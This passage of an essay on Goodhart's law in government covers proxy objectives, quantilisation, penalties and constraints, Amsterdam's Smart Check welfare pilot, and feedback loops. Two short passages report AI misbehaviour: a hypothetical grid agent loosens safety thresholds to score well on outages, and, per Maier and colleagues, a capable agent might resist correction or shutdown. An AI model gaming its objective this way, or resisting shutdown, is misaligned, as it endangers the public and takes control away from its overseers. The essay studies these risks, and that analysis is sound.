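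The adjustment for lucky errors wouldn't have helped the office, because luck played no part. Another thousand days of records at 50% to 70% wouldn't have helped either, because they would only have made the straight line more precise. Someone has to try 80%, see how long people wait, and then decide whether to try 85%.

### Moving the measure without the aim

So far the city and the office have used a measure to choose among options. If an agency instead acts on the measure directly, it can break the connection that made the measure useful. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of students who sit near the front of the class and typically get better grades. A visitor could use the seating to guess which students were doing well. But if the teacher moves the worst-performing students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear.

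A job centre could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 clients volunteer for a workshop, and 60% of them find work within six months, compared with 40% of everyone else. Altogether, 440 clients find work. A system that assumes the workshop caused the difference will predict that 600 would find work if everyone attended, and will recommend making it compulsory. If the volunteers did better only because they were more motivated, the number finding work will still be 440, and the centre will have paid for 800 more places.

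The centre could cheaply test the effect of attending by inviting a random selection of clients and comparing them with the rest. The old records can't isolate that effect because the clients who attended may already have differed from those who didn't.

Even a correct understanding of cause and effect may not be enough, because a large intervention can change the conditions under which the measurements were taken. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building windmills where the wind is strongest. Even if the wind was measured accurately, enough windmills will slow it.

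### When the formula leaves aims out

Boston's planners had a different problem, since their formula didn't count disruption at all. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, explains why leaving something out can do harm that random error usually doesn't. Its example is a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it made. The factory can make more nails by buying more machines, which changes nothing else, or by using a smaller mould, which makes each nail smaller. Smaller nails are an improvement if the old ones were uselessly large. But once the factory has made every change that has no downside, it can only make more nails by sacrificing their size or strength.

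The same thing can happen to a public budget. Suppose a city has $100 million a year for roads, buses, libraries and youth services. The benefit from each service is the square root of its spending in millions, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The four benefits matter equally, but the city's optimiser counts only roads and buses:

| Roads / buses / libraries / youth services ($ million) | Score the optimiser sees | Total benefit |
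|---|---|---|
| 9 / 9 / 41 / 41 (the starting budget) | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 10.0 | **20.0** |
| 36 / 36 / 14 / 14 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 49 / 49 / 1 / 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser does some good, because the city had neglected its roads and buses. After that, its score keeps rising while the total benefit falls. In the last step, it takes the final $2 million from libraries and youth services, which raises its score by 0.14 points but lowers the total benefit by 1.86 points.

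*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser whose objective counts only some of the attributes people care about. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute will be at its minimum. For example, an optimiser whose objective counts roads but not libraries wouldn't have finished if any library money were left, because it could move some of that money to roads and get a higher score.

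Their second theorem is about how bad things can get. It needs three further assumptions:

- If anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the achievable states that reach any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set.)
- At least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough to do great harm.
- The optimiser keeps going until its score is as high as it can get.

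Under these conditions, the optimiser will eventually push people below any given level of welfare, however low, if the minimum value the attributes can take is low enough. This is true however the search works and whichever attributes the objective counts, as long as it leaves at least one out.

The city in the table fits the first theorem, but its losses are limited, because spending can't fall below zero and a closed library does no further damage. It ends up about a quarter worse off than it started. If one of the uncounted services were flood defence, the loss could be far greater.

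For several reasons, the theorem may not apply to real agencies. Laws often set minimum levels of service. If the city had to spend at least $15 million each on libraries and youth services, the optimiser would stop at 35 / 35 / 15 / 15, with a total benefit of 19.6, which is higher than under the starting budget. The harm to Boston's uncounted aim was also limited, because a timetable can disrupt a family's morning only so much.

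Services can also support each other. If youth clubs cut vandalism at bus stops, an optimiser that counts only buses can score higher by keeping some clubs open. The model rules this out because its score depends only on the counted attributes. And few agencies pursue one fixed objective to the end, because budgets come up for debate every year and elections change what governments want.

But these escapes are matters of degree, and an agency can't assume it has them. A legal minimum protects libraries only if somebody thought to write one. Faster software also makes complete optimisation more realistic than it was when planners drew up bus routes by hand.

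### Adding aims and revising the formula

The obvious response to the theorem is to count the missing aims. In the city example, counting libraries but not youth services raises the total benefit from 14.1 to 17.3, which is still less than the city had at the start. Counting both at half their true weight raises it to 19.0. So it can be better to measure everything roughly than to measure most things well. Manheim similarly argues that if a school's measured results are half reading and half arithmetic, art and science count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them can help.

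Someone still has to notice what the measure leaves out, and that may get harder as optimisation gets stronger. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could easily forbid this trick once they had seen it. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that possible failures are far too numerous to list in advance, and prove that under their assumptions a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want.

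Their main theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. They relax this by letting designers generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. This still seems too pessimistic for most public services. A school district that learns how much families hate a 7:15 start also learns a good deal about 7:45 starts, and probably something about long bus rides. The argument is stronger for a capable agent that can act in ways nobody has considered.

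Officials can also revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a person to their model who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can change the objective or switch the system off. In the worst case this does not help, because a system that wastes resources could do great damage before the first check, so the safest choice is never to turn it on. But the person can guarantee an improvement if the system takes from uncounted attributes only what it needs for the counted ones. To do so, the person counts the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good, and changes the list before the system has gone too far.

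In the city, that means counting roads and buses only until each service gets $25 million. If the optimiser moves $4 million a year into each of the two, officials have four years to notice that libraries need protecting, but if it rewrites the whole budget overnight, they will discover the problem after the libraries have closed. The guarantee therefore depends on the system changing the world no faster than people can react. It also depends on people being able to judge how well the uncounted services are doing, and many services go uncounted because this is difficult.

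A more cautious version forbids the system from changing anything it doesn't count. This prevents the harm in the theorem, but can also prevent the benefit. If the city froze spending on libraries and youth services, the optimiser would have $18 million to divide between roads and buses, which already have $9 million each, and nothing would change.

### Stopping short of the best score

An agency can pursue its objective less hard instead of improving it. Herbert Simon called accepting a good-enough solution *satisficing*. The total benefit would be 20.0 if the city's optimiser stopped at a score of 10, and 19.5 if it stopped at 12. The losses become serious only near the maximum score.

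A target doesn't determine how the system reaches it, though. The optimiser could score 10 by spending $25 million each on roads and buses and wasting the other $50 million. A system might even look for the highest score, since that is one way to be sure of passing the target. Stopping early also leads to a worse choice where the only problem is lucky errors. The city that compared 100 training proposals instead of 10,000 gave up 9.5 points of true value.

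*Quantilisation* is a more exact form of restraint. *New paper* (2015), from the Californian research institute MIRI, summarises the idea, developed by its researcher Jessica Taylor. An agency starts with a range of ordinary options, such as the plans its staff might normally draw up. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Each option is then at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it was among the ordinary options, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high.

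Suppose an office has 1,000 ordinary plans for reorganising its work. Their predicted savings, relative to the average plan, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100,000. The predictions are right except that they leave out $5 million of damage that two of the plans would cause. Nobody knows which two. In the worst case, they are the two plans with the highest predicted savings.

| How the office chooses | Average predicted saving | Expected damage in the worst case |
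|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | $0 | $10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | $175,000 | $100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | $264,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The highest score | $324,000 | $5,000,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% leaves the office about $75,000 ahead even in the worst case, while choosing from the top 1% could leave it $736,000 behind. But by choosing from the top 10% instead of taking the highest-scoring plan, the office gives up $149,000 of predicted savings, and it gets no benefit in return if the two dangerous plans happen to have low scores.

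With q at 10%, the guarantee still allows up to ten times the usual harm, which may be intolerable if harmful plans are common among the ordinary options. It also weakens over a series of decisions. The factor of ten applies at every step, so a harmful combination of five choices could become 100,000 times as likely as before.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how far the score can understate an option's value. If the score can both understate and overstate value without limit, only copying the ordinary behaviour has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty scores: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. They did better than a full optimiser in all three. But only the strictest quantiliser clearly beat simple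 imitation of human players in the robot task, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

A bigger drawback for government is that quantilisation would probably miss the plans that staff would never have produced, which are where an optimiser is most useful. Boston's algorithm found routes that needed far fewer buses than the manual solution, and a stack of ordinary plans is unlikely to have contained one that came close. Officials might also struggle to tell residents that they chose a plan partly by lottery. Quantilisation therefore makes most sense when ordinary plans are tolerable and a hidden mistake would be very damaging.

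### The case for a limit in principle

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model has limited capacity, the data are incomplete, and the training process stops short of the best solution.
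2. The objective itself is only a proxy for what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps like these can make the proxy actively harmful.
4. Nobody can find out in advance where that point lies, so developers should stop before they might reach it.

They add that a capable agent would have reasons to resist correction, because switching it off would lower its score. Passing the breaking point could then mean an irreversible loss of control. They suggest two possible limits, which are stopping training early to leave a safety margin or restricting the size of models.

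The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is the weakest. It relies on results about heavy tails that mathematicians have proved for particular families of distributions, and outcomes are much better in the bell-curve and light-tailed cases. Maier and colleagues call the harmful outcome only a "plausible default". They argue that the gap between a complex human aim and its proxy can grow in many directions, so it is unlikely to have a thin tail. That may be true, but it is a judgement about AI objectives that doesn't follow from the theorems, and the small tests by Kwa and colleagues are mild evidence against it.

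The fourth step is also a problem for the proposal, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a given limit is on the safe side of it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, some optimisation is better than none and too much is catastrophic, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their proof doesn't show how to find the right amount. Using a smaller model or a shorter training run, as the proposal suggests, also increases two of the errors in the first step.

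Still, uncertainty about the breaking point is a good reason for caution when a mistake would be permanent. Most decisions by ordinary optimisers in government can be reversed. Boston could withdraw its timetable, and the city in the budget example can reopen a library, although a family that loses its benefits for a year may never fully recover. Agencies can watch for the breaking point as they approach it if they measure some things the optimiser doesn't count. The city could cap how much money moves between services each year, survey the people who use the libraries, and require a new decision before the next round of cuts.

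## Limits that hold in testing and fail in use

A cap on how much money can move between services protects the libraries only if the optimiser cannot exceed it. A *hard constraint* makes the optimiser discard any option that breaks the limit, however well it scores, while a *penalty*, or soft constraint, leaves the option available but lowers its score.

### Paying to break a limit

Suppose a benefits office is choosing among three policies for investigating claims, and the law allows at most 100 investigations a month of people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. The office could rule out any policy that exceeds 100. Or it could deduct a charge from the score for every wrongful investigation:

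| Policy | Wrongful investigations | Money recovered | Score with a charge of €800 | Score with a charge of €1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | €100,000 | €68,000 | **€52,000** |
| Middle | 100 | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Aggressive | 240 | €300,000 | **€108,000** | €12,000 |

Under the hard constraint, the computer picks the middle policy, which recovers the most money within the law. With the €800 charge, it picks the aggressive policy, which exceeds the limit but still scores highest after a deduction of €192,000. With the €1,200 charge, it picks the cautious policy and gives up €40,000 that the office could lawfully have recovered. No charge would lead it to pick the middle policy, for the same reason that no weights would select Plan D in the school example.

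Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen with a simple mathematical function, and argue against fixed penalties wherever a requirement isn't negotiable. Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes trial and error. In one of their experiments, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven training runs to find a penalty that achieved this. A method designed for constraints can meet the requirement in one run, and can keep raising the penalty during training for as long as the model breaks the limit.

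The office could also charge only for wrongful investigations beyond the first 100. At €1,200 each, the middle policy then comes out ahead, with €140,000 against €132,000 for the aggressive policy. But if the sums recovered rise by a quarter, the aggressive policy wins again, because breaking the limit brings in more money and the charge hasn't changed. A huge charge would work almost like a hard constraint, although *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) notes that very large penalties can make the calculation unstable.

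The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends penalties as much more robust in practice than insisting on exact compliance, and no policy open to this office would have met a hard limit of 30 wrongful investigations. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, but their best argument for hard limits in government is accountability. Anyone can check whether an office has kept to "at most 100", and raising the limit is a visible change. Cutting a penalty from €1,200 to €800 looks like technical tuning, yet here it raises wrongful investigations from 40 to 240.

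### From a legal principle to a number

Even a hard constraint limits only the quantity someone has chosen to measure, and the law often requires something less definite. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it has an objective justification. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that the aim must be legitimate, the means suitable, and the benefit in proportion to the harm, with no less harmful means available. Judges apply the test more or less strictly depending on the context, and Weerts concludes that no statistical measure can replace it.

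A programmer can't enter "be proportionate" as a constraint, so someone has to pick a number to stand in for it, and people can disagree about which one. Amsterdam argued in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check, its software for screening welfare applications, was more proportionate than its existing checks because fewer people would face unnecessary ones. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, called it disproportionate to score every applicant when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

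General legal principles don't settle such disputes. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) finds that the Dutch duties to give reasons, take care and treat people fairly are all relevant to risk scores, but are too open-ended to determine which inputs an agency should use or which kind of model is suitable.

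A model that meets a fairness limit on last year's applications may break it on this year's. This can happen because of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Weerts gives the example of a change in benefit rules, which can make past decisions a poor guide to new ones.

### Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam started work on Smart Check, software meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. Caseworkers decide which applications need a closer look, and investigators can then ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger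 share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can reveal someone's ethnicity. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which gives each input a score and adds up the scores. Staff could see how much each input contributed, although Meuwese and colleagues point out that the calculation behind each input's score is still opaque. An application with a total above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could still decide that nothing was wrong.

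Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an analysis by investigative journalists to whom the city gave its code and test results. It reports that over half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people in practice. It also reports that the city admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

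In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

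### One model, different verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| *False positive share*: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| *False positive rate*: wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
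| *False discovery rate*: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. By the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more often mistaken. Someone who thinks a flag should be equally reliable for everyone would want to correct the model in the opposite direction from someone who wants innocent people to face equal risks.

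The measures are linked by a simple formula:

false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate ÷ share of the group that needed no investigation

Based on the figures in the table, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city flagged the same share of both groups and its flags were equally reliable, each group would have the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants. Those flags would be spread among about 53 innocent people in the Dutch group but only 40 in the non-Dutch group, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

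The definitions conflict when the share of people who need investigating differs between two groups. No model can then equalise the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. It can equalise any two of them, but the third will differ. For example, if non-Dutch applicants had the same false positive and false discovery rates as Dutch applicants, the model would flag only 26% of non-Dutch applicants. It would find 27% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed investigating, compared with 44% of the Dutch applicants who did.

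A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, though it couldn't close them all. The formula therefore doesn't imply the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The city also never observed who truly needed investigating. It had only its staff's judgements, so some of the difference between 53% and 40% may come from how staff judged the two groups.

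Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It did this by *reweighting* the training data. Among past cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened whatever link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a need for investigation.

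The correction worked on the data available before the pilot. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew too. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for groups such as migrant women.

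### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applicants. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register entry, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center reports nearly 1,600 applications.

The results were poor on both of the city's main aims. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and those the model prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers started. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

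It is unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare them. According to the register, an enforcement officer checks the applications the model has flagged. This would catch some wrong flags but wouldn't show what a caseworker would have done with the applications it didn't flag.

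### Why the results changed

The rise in investigations is the easiest part to explain, because a model with fixed error rates wrongly flags more applications when fewer need investigating. Suppose it flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 30% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 450, 300 of them correctly. If only 70 do, it flags 321, 42 of them correctly. Amsterdam's training data resembled the first case, and its everyday work was probably closer to the second. The 7% in the second case is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that needed investigating.

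The city could have made up for this shift by raising the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports concludes that 0.56 was probably too low, since the pilot produced many more wrong flags relative to missed cases. But a higher cut-off wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias against Dutch applicants and women.

The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting was a deliberate correction that made the model less likely to flag people with a non-Western background. If the new applicants differed from the old ones, a correction that was right for one year could have been too strong for the next. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city hadn't tried to correct for gender.

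Staff judgements may have contributed, because they both trained the model and decided which of its flags were wrong. In the pilot, the model's measured errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. If staff became more or less ready to confirm a suspicion about one group once their decisions had consequences, the measured bias could reverse even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. But Weerts describes a related case, the Dutch checks on grants for students living away from home, in which officials selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

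Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, 44 women and 36 men, a gap of 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would occur about four times in ten. With 400 wrong flags, it would occur only about once in twenty. A pilot of 1,600 applications could easily be too small to show whether a gap is due to chance, especially for smaller groups such as single parents of a particular nationality.

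These explanations call for different remedies. A higher cut-off would reduce the excess investigations, and newer training data might correct for a shift. More cases would show whether the reversal was real. If the labels were the problem, more cases of the same kind would only make the city more confident in a faulty measurement. Having two experienced officials review the same applications independently would at least show how subjective the labels are.

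### Testing before anyone gets hurt

Mistakes in Amsterdam's first test did not affect applicants, which was a great advantage over the pilot. An agency can also run such a trial on current applications. The software scores each application as it arrives, caseworkers work as usual without seeing the score, and staff later check a sample of the cases. If the city had tested the reweighted model this way in 2023, it might have found most of the problems without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation.

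The amount of evidence a bias test needs strengthens the case for doing this first. With equal numbers of men and women, an agency would need about 800 wrong flags to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 22%. In a live pilot, it would have to wrongly investigate about 800 people to learn whether the system is unfair.

In a trial without consequences, staff can't always tell from the paperwork whether an applicant has hidden savings, and they may judge a case less carefully because nothing depends on it. Such a trial also gives no evidence about how officials behave once they can see the scores. An agency that wants to use the system eventually has to try it on real decisions.

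An agency can introduce the software in stages. The software might first handle a randomly chosen tenth of applications while caseworkers handle the rest, and take on more only after the results hold up. Random selection allows a fair comparison with the old process. Amsterdam lost that comparison if, as Lighthouse Reports says, its model completely replaced the old process. Staff should also check some applications that the software didn't flag, to find out what it misses. Small stages take longer to produce enough evidence, however, and the applicants may change in the meantime.

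A *stopping rule* states in advance what result will end a trial. Amsterdam's two criteria were whether the model was free of bias and whether it detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. As the Pulitzer Center reports them, neither criterion had a number attached, so people could argue afterwards about whether the result was bad enough to end the trial. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team wanted roughly another 12 months to test and refine the model. That was a reasonable request because 1,600 applications are too few to prove much, but a team that has spent years on a system can often find a reason for more time.

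The easiest rule would have been based on the number of investigations, which can be counted without labels or data on nationality. At the caseworkers' rate of 7%, 500 applications would lead to about 35 investigations, and the probability of more than 50 would be below 1%. The city could have agreed to pause if the total exceeded 50, and it would have had an answer well before it had enough evidence on bias.

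If an agency tests a perfectly fair model for bias ten times as the data build up, and accepts a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm each time, its overall risk of a false alarm is nearly one in five. It should therefore decide in advance how many times it will test. It should also decide how large a gap matters, since, as Weerts notes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large dataset. Because significance depends on sample size, a small pilot that finds no significant gap shouldn't count as proof of fairness.

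### The decision to stop

According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. De Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the system wasn't discriminating.

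Control worked in this case because the city had stated its aims and measured results against them, and someone with the authority to end the project did so. Stopping was also fairly easy. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte, and its caseworkers could resume the old screening. Groot Wassink could act without knowing why the bias had reversed. The city had promised a fairer and more effective system and had shown neither improvement, which was reason enough not to use the system on welfare applicants.

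Other agencies have had much less evidence to work with. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how such systems behave in use.

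However, Amsterdam exercised this control late, and few people had a share in it. In March 2022, the Participation Council had asked the city to abandon the experiment. In response to its objections, the city dropped some inputs, including age, but kept the pilot. Elected council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start testing it on real applicants. Council member Elisabeth IJmker said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

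The city also went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, notes that a second person checks every decision on a welfare application. That may catch individual mistakes, but two people with the same assumptions can agree on a biased decision. The city could run the same test on its caseworkers that it ran on the model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

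## How citizens, staff and data respond to an optimised policy

Amsterdam's applicants may have changed from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to Smart Check. But a policy can also cause a distribution shift, because people react to it and because it affects which facts an agency records.

The American economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the patterns in these models came from decisions people had made with the old policy in mind. Under a new policy people may decide differently, so a pattern that has held for years may no longer hold.

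A tax office might find that only 1% of expense claims under €500 are false. A program that allocates checks to recover as much money as possible would stop checking these small claims. But the office measured the 1% while people still thought they might get caught. Once accountants notice that small claims always go through, more clients will pad theirs, and some will split a €900 claim in two.

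Lucas wanted economists to model the aims and expectations behind people's decisions, which should change less than the decisions themselves. An office that can't do this can instead announce the new rule to a random group of taxpayers and compare their claims with everyone else's. The reaction may be small, since many taxpayers never learn which claims the office checks.

### When retraining settles down

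The usual response to changing data is to *retrain* the model, which means fitting it again to recent cases. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model itself changes the data. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

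Suppose a benefits office forecasts how many people will visit its advice centre each day, and sets staffing to match. More staff means shorter queues, which attract more visitors. If 100 people come regardless, and the rest depend on the forecast, then:

visitors = 100 + ε × forecast

Here ε is the number of extra visitors for each extra person in the forecast. Every month the office "retrains" by using last month's daily average as its new forecast:

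| Month | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 220 |
| 3 | 175 | 364 |
| 4 | 188 | 537 |
| 5 | 194 | 744 |

With ε at 0.5, the forecast settles at 200, where it equals the number of visitors it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* point. With ε at 1.2, every extra person in the forecast brings more than one extra visitor, and the forecast grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as the size of the town.

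Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. If θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model with those settings, retraining repeats this step:

new θ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(old θ)

The settings converge to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

In this formula, ε is the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. Retraining settles down if the data shift little enough compared with how sharply the error curves upwards. The advice centre's forecast minimises squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1.

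The proof needs both γ and β to exist, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where retraining never settles because one of the assumptions fails. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is then not guaranteed to settle, although a particular model might still do so. Agencies will rarely know ε in advance, but they can check whether successive versions of a model are getting closer together.

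Keeping older data can help forecasts settle. Say forecasts of a crowd put people off, so that visitors = 440 − 1.2 × forecast. If the office uses each month's visitor count as the next forecast, a first forecast of 190 is followed by 212, 186, 217 and 179, with the swings getting bigger each month. If it averages the last two months instead, the forecasts go 190, 212, 199, 194 and 205, and the swings eventually die away. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle for a wider class of problems. But the runaway forecast in the table would still run away with a two-month average, only more slowly.

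A model that has settled can also be accurate for bad reasons. In a hypothetical group of borrowers, 70% would default if the bank forecast a 50% risk, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real default rate by a quarter of a point. (The numbers are new, but Perdomo and colleagues use the same formula.) Retraining settles at a forecast of about 77%, and about 77% of the borrowers then default. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 90%, which raises the real rate to 80%. This forecast is ten points too high but has a lower error because more certain outcomes are easier to predict. A bank that cared only about predicting defaults would therefore do best with the higher forecast, even though it causes more defaults.

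### Records that confirm the targeting

Feedback can mislead an agency even if nobody outside it changes their behaviour. Inspectors find problems only where they look, so the problems they record depend partly on where they have inspected.

Suppose a city makes 1,000 food inspections a month in two districts, North and South. An inspection finds a violation 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South, however many inspections there are. The city starts with an even split, and then divides each month's inspections in proportion to the violations it found the month before:

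| Month | Inspections in North | Inspections in South | Violations found in North | Violations found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

After two years, the city has recorded 11 times as many violations in South as in North, although South's kitchens are only slightly worse. By the last row, there is about a 35% chance that the ten inspections in North find no violations. The city would then send nobody to North the next month, so it would record no violations there and never go back, even if every kitchen in North became filthy.

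If both districts had the same violation rate but North started with 60% of the recorded violations, North would on average keep 60% of the inspections. The records would continue to appear to justify this split.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. In the paper's basic model, if two areas have true crime rates of 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. This may take a very long time if old records never expire, because each new incident then changes the totals very little.

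They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents in police records, and let old records gradually expire. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported made the result less extreme but didn't correct it. The simulation assumes that police find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which favours the software.

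Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on the city's objective. If the city wants only to find as many violations as possible this month, it should send every inspector to South, where 1,000 inspections find 110 violations, compared with 105 for an even split. But it would find only five more violations, and it would stop learning about North.

An agency can correct its data for how often inspectors visit each place. If police go to one area 90% of the time, Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. The remaining incidents are proportional to the true rates. An inspection agency could do the same by dividing violations by visits, which would give the city's violation rates of 10% and 11%. Neither correction works for a place that inspectors have stopped visiting.

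### Keeping some checks for learning

The city could send 900 of its 1,000 monthly inspections to South and use the other 100 on kitchens chosen at random, 50 in each district. On average, inspectors would find only half a violation fewer a month than if all 1,000 inspections went to South. If North's violation rate doubled to 20%, the random inspections there would find about 20 violations in two months instead of 10, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

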